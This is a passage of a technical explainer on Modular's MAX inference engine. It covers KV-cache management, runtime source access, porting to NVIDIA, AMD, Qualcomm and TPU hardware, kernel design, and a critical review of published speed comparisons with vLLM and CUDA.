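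Each user needs a separate KV cache. Suppose the model has 32 layers, and each layer stores two vectors of 1,024 numbers for every token, at 16 bits per number. The cache then takes about 131 KB per token. If each of the 32 conversations is 1,000 tokens long, the caches total 4.2 GB, and reading them takes about 0.5 ms. The accelerator can therefore produce 32 tokens in roughly 2.5 ms, compared with more than 64 ms if it served the users one after another. These times exclude the arithmetic, which also takes longer as the batch grows.

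Before the model can generate anything, it has to process the prompt, a stage called prefill. A very long prompt could delay other requests, so MAX can divide it into chunks and process them over several steps. A very small chunk takes up a full step for almost no progress, so an operator can set a minimum chunk size.

The CPU also needs time to choose the requests for each batch and prepare their data. With overlap scheduling, it does this for the next batch while the accelerator runs the current one. An experimental setting extends this by keeping two steps in flight for each request.

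Batching can let one bad request affect others. Some clients send token numbers instead of text. Modular says that until the development version of October 26, a number outside the model's vocabulary made the whole batch fail, so other users lost their answers too. The server now rejects such a request before it joins a batch.

MAX accepts requests in OpenAI's format, including requests for answers that follow a given JSON schema. To enforce the schema, the server works out which tokens may come next, and the accelerator rules out all the others before choosing one. Before release 26.5, a schema that MAX couldn't handle could crash the process that runs the model. The client now gets an error message instead.

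### Storing and reusing the KV cache

Deciding how much memory to reserve for a conversation is hard because nobody knows how long it will get. If the example model accepts up to 128,000 tokens, reserving enough for the maximum would take 16.8 GB per user, which is more than the weights take, and most of it would go unused.

A paged KV cache divides the memory into fixed-size blocks and assigns them as the conversation grows. A block of 128 tokens takes up 16.8 MB, and a conversation wastes less than one block. The blocks don't have to be next to each other, because the attention kernel looks up where each one is. Modular announced paged KV caching and prefix caching for MAX on February 6, 2025, according to Plushcap.

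Prefix caching lets requests that begin with the same text share blocks. If a company puts the same 2,000 tokens of instructions before every question, MAX can process them once and reuse the results. It identifies blocks by a hash, a short number computed from their contents. The default is a fast 64-bit hash. If two different texts have the same hash, MAX could reuse the wrong results. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker might be able to cause it deliberately. Release 26.5 added the option of using SHA-256, a hash that resists such attacks. A client can also add a "salt" to a request, which limits reuse to requests with the same salt. A service could use salts to keep its customers' caches separate.

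When the accelerator's memory is full, MAX can move cache blocks to the CPU's memory or to disk. Since release 26.5, copies of a model running side by side have shared one pool for the moved blocks. The setting for CPU memory used to give the amount for each copy and now gives the total, so eight copies with a setting of 100 GB now share 100 GB instead of having 800 GB between them. Modular says a new 8-bit format halves the size of the cache with almost no loss of accuracy or speed.

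Some operators process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate tokens on another, so that long prompts don't slow down generation. MAX then has to send the KV cache from one group to the other. Before release 26.5, this worked only on NVIDIA GPUs.

### What the runtime source adds for debugging and profiling

Before October, developers could already read the serving layer, the Python code for loading and running a model, and the Mojo function that launches a kernel. In August 2026, Modular documented that this Mojo function "forwards directly" to a function in AsyncRT called `AsyncRT_DeviceContext_enqueueFunctionDirect`. Developers could not read the code behind that call, which queues the kernels, manages the device's memory and replays device graphs.

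Developers did have good tools for observing the runtime from outside. In January 2026, Modular published a guide to profiling MAX with `nsys`, NVIDIA's tool for recording what a GPU does and when. In July, Modular's *MAX Nightly 26.5.0.dev2026071805* (2026) added a way to label a stretch of Python code so that a trace shows which GPU kernels that code launched. The same version lets an operator start a trace on a running server, even one that uses device graphs. Before, operators had to enable profiling when the server started to see the kernels inside a graph.

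MAX also has tools for finding wrong results. A kernel that reads memory before anything has written to it may get leftover data that looks plausible. One debugging mode fills new memory with a pattern that counts as "not a number", so the mistake spreads visibly into the output. Another mode checks every value a kernel loads and stops the program if it finds the pattern. Modular added this second mode in release 26.3, along with a check for invalid numbers at the boundaries between compiled regions.

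These tools can show that the GPU was idle for 200 microseconds or that an allocation failed, but often not why. With the source, a developer can look up the reason, such as the runtime waiting for another stream or the allocator having no suitable block. Source access also makes it easier to find problems like the two settings that did nothing. Without the source, outsiders could see only that memory use or speed hadn't changed, which might also mean that the feature was useless. Now they can check whether the runtime ever reads the setting, and add their own timers or log messages if the answer isn't obvious.

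Source access also helps people check what a metric measures. Until release 26.5, MAX's reported time to first token was too low because it excluded the time spent reading the request and fetching its images. In the October 26 development version, Modular changed the batch execution time metric to exclude the scheduler's work when overlap scheduling is off, and warned that comparisons with older versions are "not like for like". Both figures come from the serving layer, which was already open, so outsiders could have found these problems earlier.

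The source still doesn't cover everything between a request and the chip. The chipmaker's driver prepares a device graph and carries out the launches, and NVIDIA's and Apple's drivers are largely closed. If a delay occurs in one of those drivers, a developer can now confirm that MAX made the right call at the right time, but has to take the problem to the chipmaker.

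## How MAX targets different chips

MAX deals with most differences between chips in two places, the kernels and the hardware backend. The kernels contain separate code for particular chips where one version isn't good enough for all of them, and the backend gives the rest of MAX a common way to use each chip. The Python description of a model and the serving layer normally stay the same from chip to chip.

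### What a backend has to supply

A backend has to generate machine code for its chip, manage the chip's memory, start kernels and wait for them to finish.

The Mojo compiler uses LLVM to generate machine code. LLVM has code generators for many processors, and each one translates the same low-level form of a program into one processor's instructions. Adding a chip to MAX is therefore much easier if LLVM already supports it.

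MAX programs manage accelerator memory and launch kernels through an interface called `DeviceContext`. For example, a program that adds two lists of numbers on an accelerator allocates three buffers, copies the lists into two of them, compiles the kernel, launches it and copies the result back. The backend turns each call into commands for the chipmaker's driver. *Modular and Qualcomm* (Reyes, Handa et al., 2026) shows such a program for a Qualcomm accelerator, and most of the program's calls would look the same for an NVIDIA GPU. The launch call differs because a GPU program specifies how many blocks of threads to start, while the Qualcomm program specifies a number of cores and a mask that selects threads.

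MAX compiles kernels on the machine that will run them, so Modular doesn't need a separate package for each chip. Dakkak described a single container, a ready-to-run software package, that serves models on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and CPUs. Developers can also compile for an accelerator that the machine lacks by requesting a "virtual device". Until July, MAX ignored this setting on Macs and used the Mac's own GPU without a warning, according to Modular's *MAX Nightly 26.5.0.dev2026070706 (Mojo 1.0.0b3.dev2026070706) Released* (2026).

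A chip with a backend can run simple kernels, but not necessarily whole models. In January 2026, MAX began to report the GPU in Apple's chips as an available accelerator, so programs that use an accelerator when one is available started to select it. Modular warned in the release notes that most MAX models didn't work on Apple GPUs yet, partly because kernels for that hardware were missing. Modular extended its support for Apple GPUs with release 26.4 in June (Modular, 2026), and the port of Nemotron-H followed in July.

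Modular has added chips gradually. A Modular employee explained in the forum thread *Optimization for TPU (Cloud)* that the company picks individual architectures and gets each one working well before moving on to the next. Covering a single maker's range can take several rounds. Release 26.2, in March 2026, added NVIDIA's B300, Jetson Thor and DGX Spark and AMD's consumer GPUs, long after Modular first supported both companies' chips.

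### Choosing code at compile time

Many operations follow a simple pattern, such as a "map", which applies the same function to every element, or a "reduction", which combines many elements into one, as a sum does. Reyes and colleagues explain that Modular separates the function from the schedule, which determines how the chip divides the elements among its cores and threads. A programmer implementing ReLU, for example, only has to write max(0, x). A GPU's schedule might assign a few elements to each of many thousands of threads, while a CPU's schedule assigns a long stretch to each of a few dozen cores. Once somebody has written a pattern's schedule for a new chip, every operation with that pattern can use it.

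Larger kernels need more decisions, which programmers mark with the keyword `comptime` so that the Mojo compiler evaluates them before the program runs. The compiler keeps only the branch for the target chip, so the finished kernel doesn't check which chip it is on, and NVIDIA-only instructions never reach the AMD code generator. Programmers also use `comptime` for settings such as how much data a kernel loads at once.

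C++ can also do this through templates, which NVIDIA's CUTLASS library relies on heavily. Riccardi (2026), in *Structured Mojo Kernels Part 4*, argues that templates are effectively a separate language with strange syntax and confusing error messages, while compile-time code in Mojo looks like any other Mojo code. Both languages can produce specialised code, so the argument is about how easy kernels are to write and maintain.

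### Matrix multiplication on NVIDIA and AMD

Matrix multiplication is a good test of portability because it accounts for much of a language model's arithmetic and is fast only if the kernel uses the chip's special hardware.

If a GPU computes each element of the matrix product A × B separately, it has to read a row of A and a column of B for each one. When A has K columns, that's 2 × K numbers per element. Fast kernels instead compute the output in rectangular tiles. A tile of 128 rows and 256 columns contains 32,768 elements and needs 128 rows of A and 256 columns of B, or 384 × K numbers in total. That's about 0.012 × K numbers per element, roughly 170 times fewer than when each element is computed separately.

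Whole rows and columns usually don't fit in shared memory, the small, fast memory inside each of a GPU's compute units. The kernel therefore loads a slice of them, multiplies it, adds the products to running totals and moves on to the next slice. To avoid waiting, it loads later slices while it works on the current one, which requires room for several slices, or "stages". If each slice is 64 numbers deep and each number takes 16 bits, a stage takes 48 KB. NVIDIA's B200 has 228 KB of shared memory per compute unit, enough for four stages. AMD's MI355X has 160 KB, enough for three. The same method works on both chips, but they fit different numbers of stages, so it makes sense to leave the number as a compile-time setting.

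*Structured Mojo Kernels Part 2* (Riccardi, 2026) divides the kernel into three components. `TileIO` moves data into shared memory, `TilePipeline` signals when a stage is ready to use or free to refill, and `TileOp` does the multiplication. Each has an NVIDIA version and an AMD version because the hardware differs in almost every respect that affects them.

| | NVIDIA B200 | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|
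| Threads that run in lockstep | 32, a "warp" | 64, a "wave" |
| Registers (each thread's fastest storage) | Some warps can have more than others | Every wave gets an equal share |
| Loading data (`TileIO`) | A dedicated unit copies a tile by itself | The waves load a tile together |
| Signalling (`TilePipeline`) | Hardware barriers, which also count arriving bytes | Atomic counters or a general barrier |
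| Running totals (`TileOp`) | 256 KB of dedicated tensor memory | Registers |

The register rule changes how the whole kernel is organised. On the B200, Modular gives each of the seven warps in its matrix kernel a fixed role, such as loading data or writing out results. The loading warps need few registers, so the multiplying warps can have more. On the MI355X, a wave that only loads data would still get a full share of registers. If half the waves only loaded data, close to half of the registers would go to waste, because the multiplying waves couldn't use them.

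Modular's AMD kernel therefore uses all eight waves for both loading and multiplying. The first four multiply data from one stage while the other four load the next stage, and then the two groups swap. This "ping-pong" arrangement needs only two stages and keeps all the registers in use.

Smaller differences can also cause errors. On AMD, `TilePipeline` uses a counter in shared memory to record that a wave has finished. Only the first thread of the wave may increase it, because all 64 threads run the same instruction and would otherwise add 64 instead of 1. On the B200, the kernel has to allocate and release tensor memory explicitly. If it releases the memory before another warp has read the totals, that warp reads garbage. If it never releases the memory, the next kernel can't allocate any. Modular ties the release to the end of a block of Mojo code so that authors can't forget it. The AMD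 version doesn't need this because the compiler manages the registers.

The division into tiles, the loop over slices, the compile-time settings and the way the kernel describes data in memory all carry over. The new parts are the loading, the signalling, the storage of totals and, for now, the overall coordination of the waves. One kernel gives its warps fixed roles and the other makes its waves alternate, so Riccardi's claim that the kernel logic that combines the components "does not change" between platforms is not true of these two kernels.

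In April 2026, Modular planned to write a single kernel for both AMD and NVIDIA chips. The first version would use fixed roles, software barriers and ordinary loads on AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's A100 and H100, and Riccardi expected it to be slower than the specialised kernels. Engineers would then replace one component at a time with a version for a particular chip, without changing the rest. Riccardi describes this kind of portability as "progressive specialization, not source compatibility", which is more accurate than "Same code, new silicon", Modular's slogan for the Qualcomm port in August.

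The evidence that the components save work comes from adding new operations, not from supporting new chips. By Modular's count, convolution took about 130 lines of new code with these components and about 870 with CUTLASS. Support for a compact number format took about 200 lines instead of 1,500. Both examples run on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Supporting a new generation from the same maker can require much more work. Taha, Liu and Wang (2025) wrote *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* because existing guides to writing fast kernels covered only NVIDIA's two earlier generations, Ampere and Hopper.

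### Describing data in memory with TileTensor

All three components use `TileTensor`, a Mojo type that combines data with a description of its layout in memory. Hermann (2026), in *TileTensor Part 1*, explains that a layout has a shape and a set of strides, which give the distance in memory between neighbours along each dimension. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 8 columns might have strides of 8 and 1. The element in row r and column c is then at position

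8r + c

so moving down a row means skipping 8 positions. A different pair of strides describes a matrix stored by columns, and nested shapes describe tiles. A kernel that takes the layout from the type doesn't need a different formula for each case.

Shared memory consists of separate banks, so strides alone aren't enough. If several threads in a warp access different addresses in the same bank, they have to take turns. On a simplified chip with eight banks, position p might belong to bank p mod 8. If eight threads read the first column of rows 0 to 7, they need positions 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56. All of these are in bank 0, so the read takes eight turns.

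A "swizzle" avoids this by shuffling each row differently. For the first eight rows, it could store the element at

8r + (c XOR r)

where XOR compares the binary digits of two numbers and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The first column now occupies positions 0, 9, 18 and so on up to 63, which are all in different banks, and the eight threads can read it at once. No choice of strides produces this pattern, so `TileTensor` represents the swizzle separately. On a chip with different banks, the author changes this description and the compiler generates the new address calculations.

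The compiler can also reject a layout that a kernel doesn't support. In one of Hermann's examples, a kernel requires a matrix stored by rows, and the editor marks an error if a developer passes one stored by columns. In CuTe, NVIDIA's C++ library for layouts, the usual way to write a kernel accepts any tensor, so a mistake may show up only as a wrong result. Hermann also gives a CuTe version with much stricter types, but it needs seven template parameters to add two vectors. The main advantage of `TileTensor` is therefore that the safe version is easier to write. By April 2026, it was the default tensor type in Modular's kernel library.

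### Bringing MAX to Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100

NVIDIA, AMD and Apple GPUs differ in many details but have similar programming models. The Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra, the first non-GPU accelerator that Modular added to MAX, is an NPU (neural processing unit), a chip designed specifically for neural networks. On August 18, 2026, Reyes and colleagues published their account of the bring-up, the work of making MAX run on the new hardware. Engineers from Modular and Qualcomm had worked on the bring-up for several months by then, so most of it took place before Qualcomm owned Modular.

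Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra card contains four separate chips. Each chip has 32 GB of memory and 16 cores, and each core has a vector engine (HVX) and a matrix engine (HMX). On a GPU, a developer writes code for one thread, and the hardware runs it for 32 or 64 threads in lockstep. A thread on the Qualcomm chip instead issues instructions that each process a whole vector of numbers. Modular could have imitated the GPU's model on this chip but decided it didn't need to.

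Memory also works differently. A GPU has caches that automatically keep recently used data close to the arithmetic units, whereas kernels for the Qualcomm chip have to divide data into pieces that fit in a small on-chip memory and explicitly copy each piece in from main memory. The Qualcomm chip's matrix engine requires data in a special arrangement, the "crouton" layout, and converting data to it takes time.

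The table lists what the team reused and what it added at each layer.

| Layer | Reused | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | `max serve` and its benchmarking tools | No changes |
| Models | MAX's Python model descriptions | A version of GPT-2 with fused operations |
| Graph compiler | Compilation and automatic fusion | Connections to the new kernels |
| Kernels | Patterns for simple operations | Matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation and others |
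| Runtime | The `DeviceContext` interface | A version that calls Qualcomm's driver interface |
| Code generation | LLVM's existing support for Qualcomm's Hexagon processors | Access to the matrix engine and the copying hardware |
| Links between chips | MAX's method of splitting a model | Qualcomm's communication library, QCCL |

LLVM could already generate code for the vector engine, so the Mojo compiler could build on that support. `DeviceContext` needed few changes, though the team had to adapt it to a single work queue instead of the several that GPUs offer.

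Passing inputs to a kernel was a bigger obstacle. A Mojo kernel declares each input with its own type, but Qualcomm's interface passes one array of pointers. Compiler engineers would normally write a special step to convert one to the other. Modular instead wrote ordinary Mojo code that inspects a kernel's inputs during compilation and generates a small wrapper to unpack the array. This also made compilation faster, and it supports the claim that Mojo's compile-time features reduce the work of adding a chip.

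The team then ran a single elementwise operation through the graph compiler. This tested the path from a graph to the chip before anyone had written a complicated kernel.

The first full model was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The team had it running end to end within weeks of getting matrix multiplication to work. It was initially 1.6 times slower than the team's PyTorch baseline, and about three weeks of tuning brought it to 6.7 times the baseline's speed.

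Much of the tuning reduced the time spent launching kernels and calling the driver. The team also wrote a separate kernel for producing one token at a time, when the model multiplies its weights by a single vector. Converting data for the matrix engine isn't worthwhile for so little arithmetic, so this kernel uses the vector engine. With larger batches, MAX switches to the matrix engine because the same conversion is then used for many tokens.

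The team got GPT-2 running in only a few days. The original model description could run on this chip, but the team made a chip-specific variant with fused operations to make it fast. Modular's statement that developers have to rewrite "none" of their stack for a new accelerator is therefore too strong.

**Gemma 4.** The next model was the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. Its weights take roughly 60 GB as 16-bit numbers, nearly twice the memory of one chip. The team split them across all four chips, which leaves about 17 GB on each for the KV cache and other data. Each layer ends with all-reduce steps to combine the partial results, as in the two-GPU example above.

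Kernel engineers had started on Gemma 4 while others were still working on GPT-2, since they could test a Mojo kernel without a complete model. Attention was probably the hardest kernel. They adapted the design of FlashAttention 4, a fast attention kernel for GPUs, and their version was the first on this hardware that could read a paged KV cache. The finished model's output matched a 16-bit reference within the permitted tolerance, and `max serve` could load the model without changes. The team later added an 8-bit KV cache and a format with roughly 6 bits per weight, which by my arithmetic would shrink the weights to about 23 GB.

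In the last three weeks of the bring-up, the team added speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. With three proposed tokens, the large model processes four positions per pass instead of one, which is enough work to justify using the matrix engine.

The team also added a second version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, of which only 3.8 billion are active for any token. This model needed one kernel to choose the experts for each token and another to run the chosen experts efficiently. Each kernel took a couple of days to enable and tune. The usual way to run such a model on several chips is to put different experts on different chips and send tokens between them. Qualcomm's communication library still relied on the host CPU to coordinate every transfer, so the team split every expert across all four chips instead.

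Reyes and colleagues write that it took "under six months" to get from the first Gemma 4 kernel to a live serving endpoint, but also that it took less than three months to get from a working Mojo compiler to serving Gemma 4. They don't explain the difference, though the shorter figure may end at the first successful test of the server and the longer one at a public service. Six months is the safer figure for another chipmaker to use in planning, but it leaves out the earlier work on the compiler.

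Support for Qualcomm's newer Dragonfly AI200 was much less complete in August. The Mojo compiler worked on the chip and GPT-2 ran, but the team was still validating and optimising the rest of the stack. The AI200 has more memory, a much faster matrix engine and built-in support for fp8 and bf16, number formats that many recent models use. On Qualcomm hardware generally, the team still had to reduce the overhead of all-reduce during token generation, support longer contexts and add models beyond Gemma 4. The port was therefore still early when Modular announced at its conference that the platform "now supports" Dragonfly.

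### The TPU and Trainium ports, and the tenfold claim

The engineering firm HTEC brought MAX to Google's TPUs. Modular reported that this took "only a few months with only a few engineers", and that its own staff supported the work but didn't lead it. This is the best evidence so far that people outside Modular can add a very different kind of chip. The evidence would be stronger if Modular had said which models ran, on which generation of TPU, or how fast. Modular published even less about AWS Trainium, which it only listed as supported. In August, Modular expected to bring all the new accelerators into production "over the coming months".

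Modular also claimed that it had brought up each of these platforms with a "more than 10x reduction in engineering effort" compared with what such work traditionally requires. It didn't name an earlier port for comparison or state how many hours its own work or a traditional port took.

If HTEC used four engineers for four months, its port took 16 engineer-months. For the claim to hold, a conventional port would have to take more than 160, or more than 13 people working for a year. That seems plausible for a chipmaker that writes its own compiler, kernels and serving software. But these projects built on a lot of existing work. In Qualcomm's case, LLVM's code generator, the driver interface and the communication library all existed before Modular connected them to MAX. A fair comparison would have to either count such work for both kinds of port or exclude it from both.

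A chipmaker can also avoid writing everything itself by extending a compiler other than MAX. IBM originally built a compiler, sendnn, from scratch to run PyTorch models on its Spyre accelerator. PyTorch's *Extending Inductor for the IBM Spyre Accelerator* (2026) describes how IBM recently replaced sendnn with an extension of Inductor, PyTorch's open-source compiler. For a chipmaker today, the more useful comparison is between extending MAX and extending a compiler like Inductor, and a tenfold saving over building from scratch wouldn't show which is better.

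### What an outside chipmaker can do with the published backends

An older version of Modular's *MAX & Mojo Community License* allowed applications to run only on hardware that MAX expressly supported, so a chipmaker faced a legal obstacle as well as a technical one. Modular dropped its device restrictions in August 2026, two months before it published the backends.

A chipmaker could now follow roughly the same path as the Qualcomm team. It would first connect its chip's code generator to the Mojo compiler, or write a generator if LLVM doesn't have one. Using one of the published backends as an example, it would then implement memory allocation, copying, launching kernels and waiting for work to finish. It would test the connection to the graph compiler with a single elementwise operation, then test a complete model with GPT-2. Fast kernels for matrix multiplication and attention would take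 longer to write, and a model too large for one chip would also need a communication library. Kernel authors could start early, as they did for Gemma 4. Since August, Modular has documented the GPU programming interfaces together with its kernels in what it now calls the MAX accelerator library.

The published code will help most with chips that resemble GPUs. A company whose accelerator has several queues, blocks of threads and automatic caches can probably adapt much of the AMD or NVIDIA backend. Modular hasn't released the source of the Qualcomm and TPU plugins, which would be the best examples for an NPU or a TPU-like chip. The engineering post explains how the team solved several problems on the Cloud AI 100, such as the array of pointers, but a chipmaker would have to write its own code for these solutions.

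The interface may also change soon. Reyes and colleagues were working on a more generic `DeviceContext` that would let hardware companies write backends themselves. A backend written for the October source might need substantial changes when the new version arrives, so a chipmaker that isn't in a hurry may prefer to wait. One that starts now would be better off writing its kernels first, since they depend less on this interface.

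A chipmaker that writes a MAX backend could contribute its code generation work to the Mojo compiler, which Modular opened to outside contributions in September 2026. It would probably have to maintain the rest of the backend privately, because Modular is accepting only bug fixes to MAX at first.

An outside company wouldn't automatically get the help that the earlier projects had. Qualcomm's engineers met regularly with Modular's, and together they changed the driver interface when MAX exposed problems in it. Modular also supported HTEC, which did its work before the source was public, presumably with private access. Modular planned to launch its alliance programme for hardware makers within a few months of the October release. Until then, a chipmaker without a private agreement has the source, the documentation and the public forum.

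## What has been measured about MAX's speed

Software that runs on several makers' chips has usually been slower than software written for one maker's chips. *High-Performance Portable GPU Primitives for Arbitrary Types and Operators in Julia* (2026) lists earlier measurements of the difference. One group found that portable code was 5 to 30% slower than code for a single architecture, and another found that it was two to three times slower than CUDA on NVIDIA's V100. Modular disputes that portable code has to be slow, and in November 2025 it called MAX "the fastest fully portable inference engine". In tests, portable Mojo kernels have matched the chipmakers' own languages on some tasks and been much slower on others, and MAX's server has been faster than its rival vLLM in some tests and slower in others.

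### Throughput, latency and time to first token

Throughput is the number of tokens a server produces per second for all its users combined. Latency is how long a user waits for all or part of an answer. The most common latency figure is the time to first token, measured from sending a request to receiving the first token of the response. After that, users mostly notice the output speed, the rate at which the rest of their answer arrives.

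Improving one of these can make another worse. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, going from one user to 32 slows each user's output from about 500 tokens per second to 400, but raises total throughput to 12,800. Benchmark results therefore have to include either how many requests the server was handling or how fast each user's answer arrived. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on B300* reports 11,209 tokens per second per GPU at 50 tokens per second for each user.

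### Mojo kernels against CUDA and HIP

The most careful outside test covers the Mojo language, not MAX as a whole. For *Mojo* (2025), Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues ported four scientific programs to the language and ran the same source on an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD MI300A. They compared the Mojo code with CUDA on the H100 and with HIP, AMD's similar programming model, on the MI300A. They ran each test at least 100 times on dedicated hardware, discarded the first step and didn't tune the Mojo code for either chip.

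Two of the programs depend mainly on memory speed. The seven-point stencil updates each cell of a three-dimensional grid from its own value and those of its six neighbours, and BabelStream copies, scales, adds and multiplies long arrays. The third, miniBUDE, estimates how well two molecules fit together and depends mainly on arithmetic speed. The fourth, Hartree–Fock, is a quantum chemistry calculation in which many threads use atomic operations to add to the same numbers.

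| Test | Mojo's speed on the H100 (CUDA = 100%) | Mojo's speed on the MI300A (HIP = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stencil | 82–87% | 100% |
| BabelStream: copy, multiply, add, triad | 101–102% | 100% |
| BabelStream: dot product | 78% | 100% |
| miniBUDE | 59–82% | 38% |
| Hartree–Fock, 64 to 256 atoms | 233–252% | Under 1% |
| Hartree–Fock, 1,024 atoms | 1.7% | No Mojo result |

Mojo did well where memory was the limit. It was slower than CUDA on the stencil because, according to the profiler, the CUDA version used registers and caches more efficiently. The dot product comparison isn't quite like for like, because the CUDA version sets its block size for the particular NVIDIA GPU, while Godoy and colleagues kept the Mojo version portable. The 22% loss is therefore a fair measure of how much portability reduced performance in that case, but a Mojo programmer targeting only NVIDIA GPUs could probably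 recover some of it.

The miniBUDE results partly reflect Mojo's lack of "fast math", a compiler option in CUDA and HIP that gives up some numerical accuracy for speed. On the H100, Mojo's speed mostly fell between CUDA's with fast math and CUDA's without it. On the MI300A, Mojo was slower than HIP even with HIP's fast math turned off, so the missing option can't explain the whole gap.

The Hartree–Fock results were the strangest. On the H100, Mojo took 187 milliseconds with 256 atoms and CUDA took 472. With 1,024 atoms and a more detailed calculation, Mojo took 147 seconds and CUDA took 2.7. On the MI300A, Mojo took 25 seconds with 256 atoms, about 140 times as long as HIP, which took 0.18 seconds. Godoy and colleagues suspected a corner case in the language and called for more analysis.

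The study also gives each program a portability score, the mean of Mojo's relative speeds across the runs. Hartree–Fock and the stencil both score 0.92, although Mojo's relative speed never fell below 82% on the stencil and ranged from under 1% to 252% on Hartree–Fock. Godoy and colleagues warn that the score is misleading for Hartree–Fock because gains on one chip cancel losses on the other.

The memory-bound results are the most relevant to language models, since generating tokens for a few users consists largely of reading weights from memory. None of the four programs uses the special matrix hardware that large batches depend on. The study also used a development version of Mojo from June 2025, the same month that Modular announced support for AMD's MI300 series, so it probably understates what Mojo can do on AMD today. The code is public, and rerunning it with Mojo 1.0 would be a useful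 check.

The study also tested something slightly different from what matters for MAX. It ran one source on two chips, while MAX's matrix kernels contain separate parts for NVIDIA and AMD. A fast MAX kernel is therefore evidence that programmers can write fast code in Mojo, but not that a single kernel is fast everywhere.

*Mojo* (2026), a newer paper on financial computing, puts the Mojo language's performance within 10 to 20% of hand-tuned C++ or CUDA. But it calibrated its performance data from published benchmarks, including Modular's own, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

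### Modular's own results

The table lists Modular's main speed claims. A dash means that the claim doesn't include the detail.

| Date | Workload | Chip | Number format | Compared with | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | FLUX.2, images of 1024 × 1024 pixels | B200 | – | PyTorch's compiler | 4.1 times as fast |
| March 2026 | Inworld's text-to-speech | – | – | Unmodified vLLM | About 70% faster |
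| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | B200 | – | vLLM | 15% higher throughput |
| Spring 2026 | Grouped matrix multiplication for Kimi K2.5 | B200 | NVFP4 | FlashInfer | Faster on every tested shape |
| Spring 2026 | Attention, processing prompts | MI355X | – | – | About 13% faster |

Modular's most specific kernel claim is about grouped matrix multiplication, which carries out the multiplications for many experts at once in a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2.5. With release 26.3, Modular reported that its kernel for NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit number format, was faster than FlashInfer's on all the matrix shapes it tested, for both prompts and token generation. FlashInfer is a highly competitive open-source library of fast kernels for language models, so this is a strong result, but the release notes don't give the margin or list the shapes.

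The image-generation figure is much larger, but Modular has used it in a comparison it doesn't support. On a product page from March 2026, Modular answers the question of how it compares with vLLM by citing "up to 4x faster inference than PyTorch torch.compile". That figure compares Modular with PyTorch's compiler, not vLLM, on image generation, which the same page says vLLM doesn't support. For text, Modular claimed a 15% lead over vLLM in *Day Zero Launch* (2026), published on the day Google released Gemma 4, before anyone had had much time to tune either server for the model.

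Quality settings could also affect the image comparison. Modular describes the images as "virtually identical" to PyTorch's, with a configurable tolerance. MAX has optional caches for image models that skip some of the model's passes. If the test used one, part of the gain came from skipping passes rather than from better compilation.

Modular's evidence is weaker for AMD chips. Modular names no rival for its 13% gain in attention, which is presumably over its own earlier kernel. It also calculated that an image costs $0.00194 on a B200 and $0.00139 on an MI355X, 28% less. It assumed about one second per image on either chip and rental prices of $7 and $5 per hour, so the whole saving comes from the cheaper rental. That assumption implies that MAX is about equally fast on both chips, which would be good evidence of portability if Modular had published the times. None of these figures compares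 MAX with rival software on the same AMD chip.

In November 2025, Modular reported "over 2x performance compared to vLLM" on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text. Modular didn't specify the chip, the vLLM version or the load in its announcement. The claim still circulates, but it is now mostly of historical interest because both servers have changed a great deal since.

### Why a fast kernel doesn't prove a fast server

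A kernel accounts for only part of the time a server spends on each token. If grouped matrix multiplications take 30% of that time and a new kernel makes them 20% faster, their share of the original time falls to 25%, and the server becomes about 5% faster overall. Slow kernel launches or poor scheduling could easily cancel that gain. Engineers on the vLLM project reported a gain of about this size on the model Qwen 3.5 397B, where a fix to one fusion step improved the time per output token by about 5%.

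Two small outside tests compared MAX and vLLM as complete servers. Both used the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and they reached opposite results.

In July 2025, the GPU marketplace Vast.ai sent five prompts, one at a time, to a MAX server and a vLLM server. *Modular MAX vs vLLM Performance Comparison on Vast.ai* (2025) reports an average of 89.9 tokens per second for MAX and 75.9 for vLLM, a lead of 18%. Vast.ai estimated the number of tokens by splitting the text at spaces, a crude method but the same for both servers. MAX also had roughly half the average time to first token, 0.111 seconds against 0.215. But nearly all of that difference came from vLLM's first request, which took 0.698 seconds, and the medians were 0.086 and 0.085. A few warm-up requests would probably have removed MAX's advantage on that measure.

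In *Inference performance issue*, a user on Modular's forum reports that MAX 25.6, the release before the one in November 2025, was slower than vLLM. The user ran both servers on an H100 with default settings, ten simultaneous requests, and 200 tokens each for prompt and answer. MAX produced 800 tokens per second and vLLM about 1,324. The time to first token was about 40 milliseconds for MAX and 20 for vLLM. Modular's staff reproduced the results, confirmed that MAX was using 16-bit numbers as intended, and found that turning on prefix caching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They added that Modular's own benchmarks use a different tool and more realistic text.

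This second test is better because it included a warm-up and 500 requests, and because the company whose product lost confirmed the result. But it covered only one model at one load, on a version of MAX that is now more than a year old.

The number of simultaneous requests may explain part of the disagreement. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) compared vLLM with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an L40S GPU. With one request at a time, TensorRT-LLM had 35% higher throughput, but vLLM was 3% ahead at 50 requests and 19% ahead at 100. Each setting was measured only once, so the 3% lead means little, but the reversal is clear. The study didn't include MAX. Anyone comparing MAX with another server would need to test several loads, including the one they expect in practice.

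### Modular's hosted endpoints

Most of the recent outside evidence concerns Modular Cloud, the company's hosted service. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, sends requests to many companies' endpoints (the addresses through which customers use a model). According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm runs tests every six hours and measures every workload with multiple requests running at once.

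Artificial Analysis compared ten providers of Gemma 4 31B without reasoning, using data from late September 2026 or later. Modular had the fastest output, at 290.2 tokens per second, compared with 204.7 for SambaNova and 154.3 for FriendliAI. It also had the shortest time to first token, at 0.39 seconds. At these speeds, a 500-token answer would take about 2.2 seconds in total with Modular, 4.3 with FriendliAI and 5.4 with SambaNova, which had faster output than FriendliAI but took 3 seconds to start.

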